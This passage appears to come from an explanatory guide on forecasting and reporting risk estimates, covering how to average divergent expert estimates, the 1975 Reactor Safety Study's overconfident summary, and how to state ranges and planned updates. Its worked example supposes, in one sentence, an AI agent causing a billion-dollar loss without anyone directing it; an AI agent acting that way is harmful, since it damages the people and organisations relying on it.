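Until then, a reader with no reason to prefer either group could average their extinction estimates of 0.38 percent and 3 percent. The ordinary average is 1.7 percent, and the geometric average is 1.1 percent. Publishing both groups' estimates is more informative than publishing either average, because readers can then see that the experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of eight.

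### Reporting the number

A report that leaves out how uncertain its estimates are can lose credibility, as the first large study of reactor risk did. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study used event trees to estimate the chance of a meltdown. According to the NRC's history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, the summary presented very low probabilities with an assurance that hid their uncertainty. Critics attacked the study, and the NRC disavowed the summary. The same history says the Three Mile Island accident later restored the study's reputation. A small leak and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown there, and the study had treated both as important sources of risk, so its analysis proved more useful than its headline numbers.

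For an AI incident, an adviser could write: "I think there is a 3 percent chance, or about 1 in 33, that an AI agent will cause a loss of at least $1 billion next year without anyone directing it to. Careful estimates could range from 0.5 to 7 percent. I started from large software failures, which happen about once in ten years, and assumed that agents would cause about a third of them."

A reader can dispute any part of that statement. Someone who thinks agents will cause only one in 20 software disasters can change that share from a third to a twentieth and get 0.5 percent. A reader estimating the chance that a contract resolves yes can adjust for late disclosure and strict rulings. Giving the number as both a percentage and odds helps because people's answers about small risks can change greatly with the format.

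The range should come with an explanation of what it covers. Siu and colleagues found that in older reactor studies, the upper end of the range was typically at least ten times the lower end. Even those ranges usually covered only uncertainty about the model's inputs, not the possibility that the model itself was wrong. An adviser who gives a range still needs to give a best estimate, because the $1 million safeguard breaks even at 2 percent and a range of 0.5 to 7 percent doesn't settle whether to buy it.

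The adviser should also say in advance what would change the estimate, and by how much. Suppose an outside audit of a widely used agent is due before the year starts and has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. The adviser would go up to 12 percent if it found one. They should then go down to 2 percent if it didn't, because the possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the current one:

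0.10 × 12 + 0.90 × 2 = 3.

If an adviser thinks an audit has a 10 percent chance of going badly, and would raise their estimate to 12 percent after a bad audit but leave it at 3 percent after a good one, their estimate should already be 3.9 percent.
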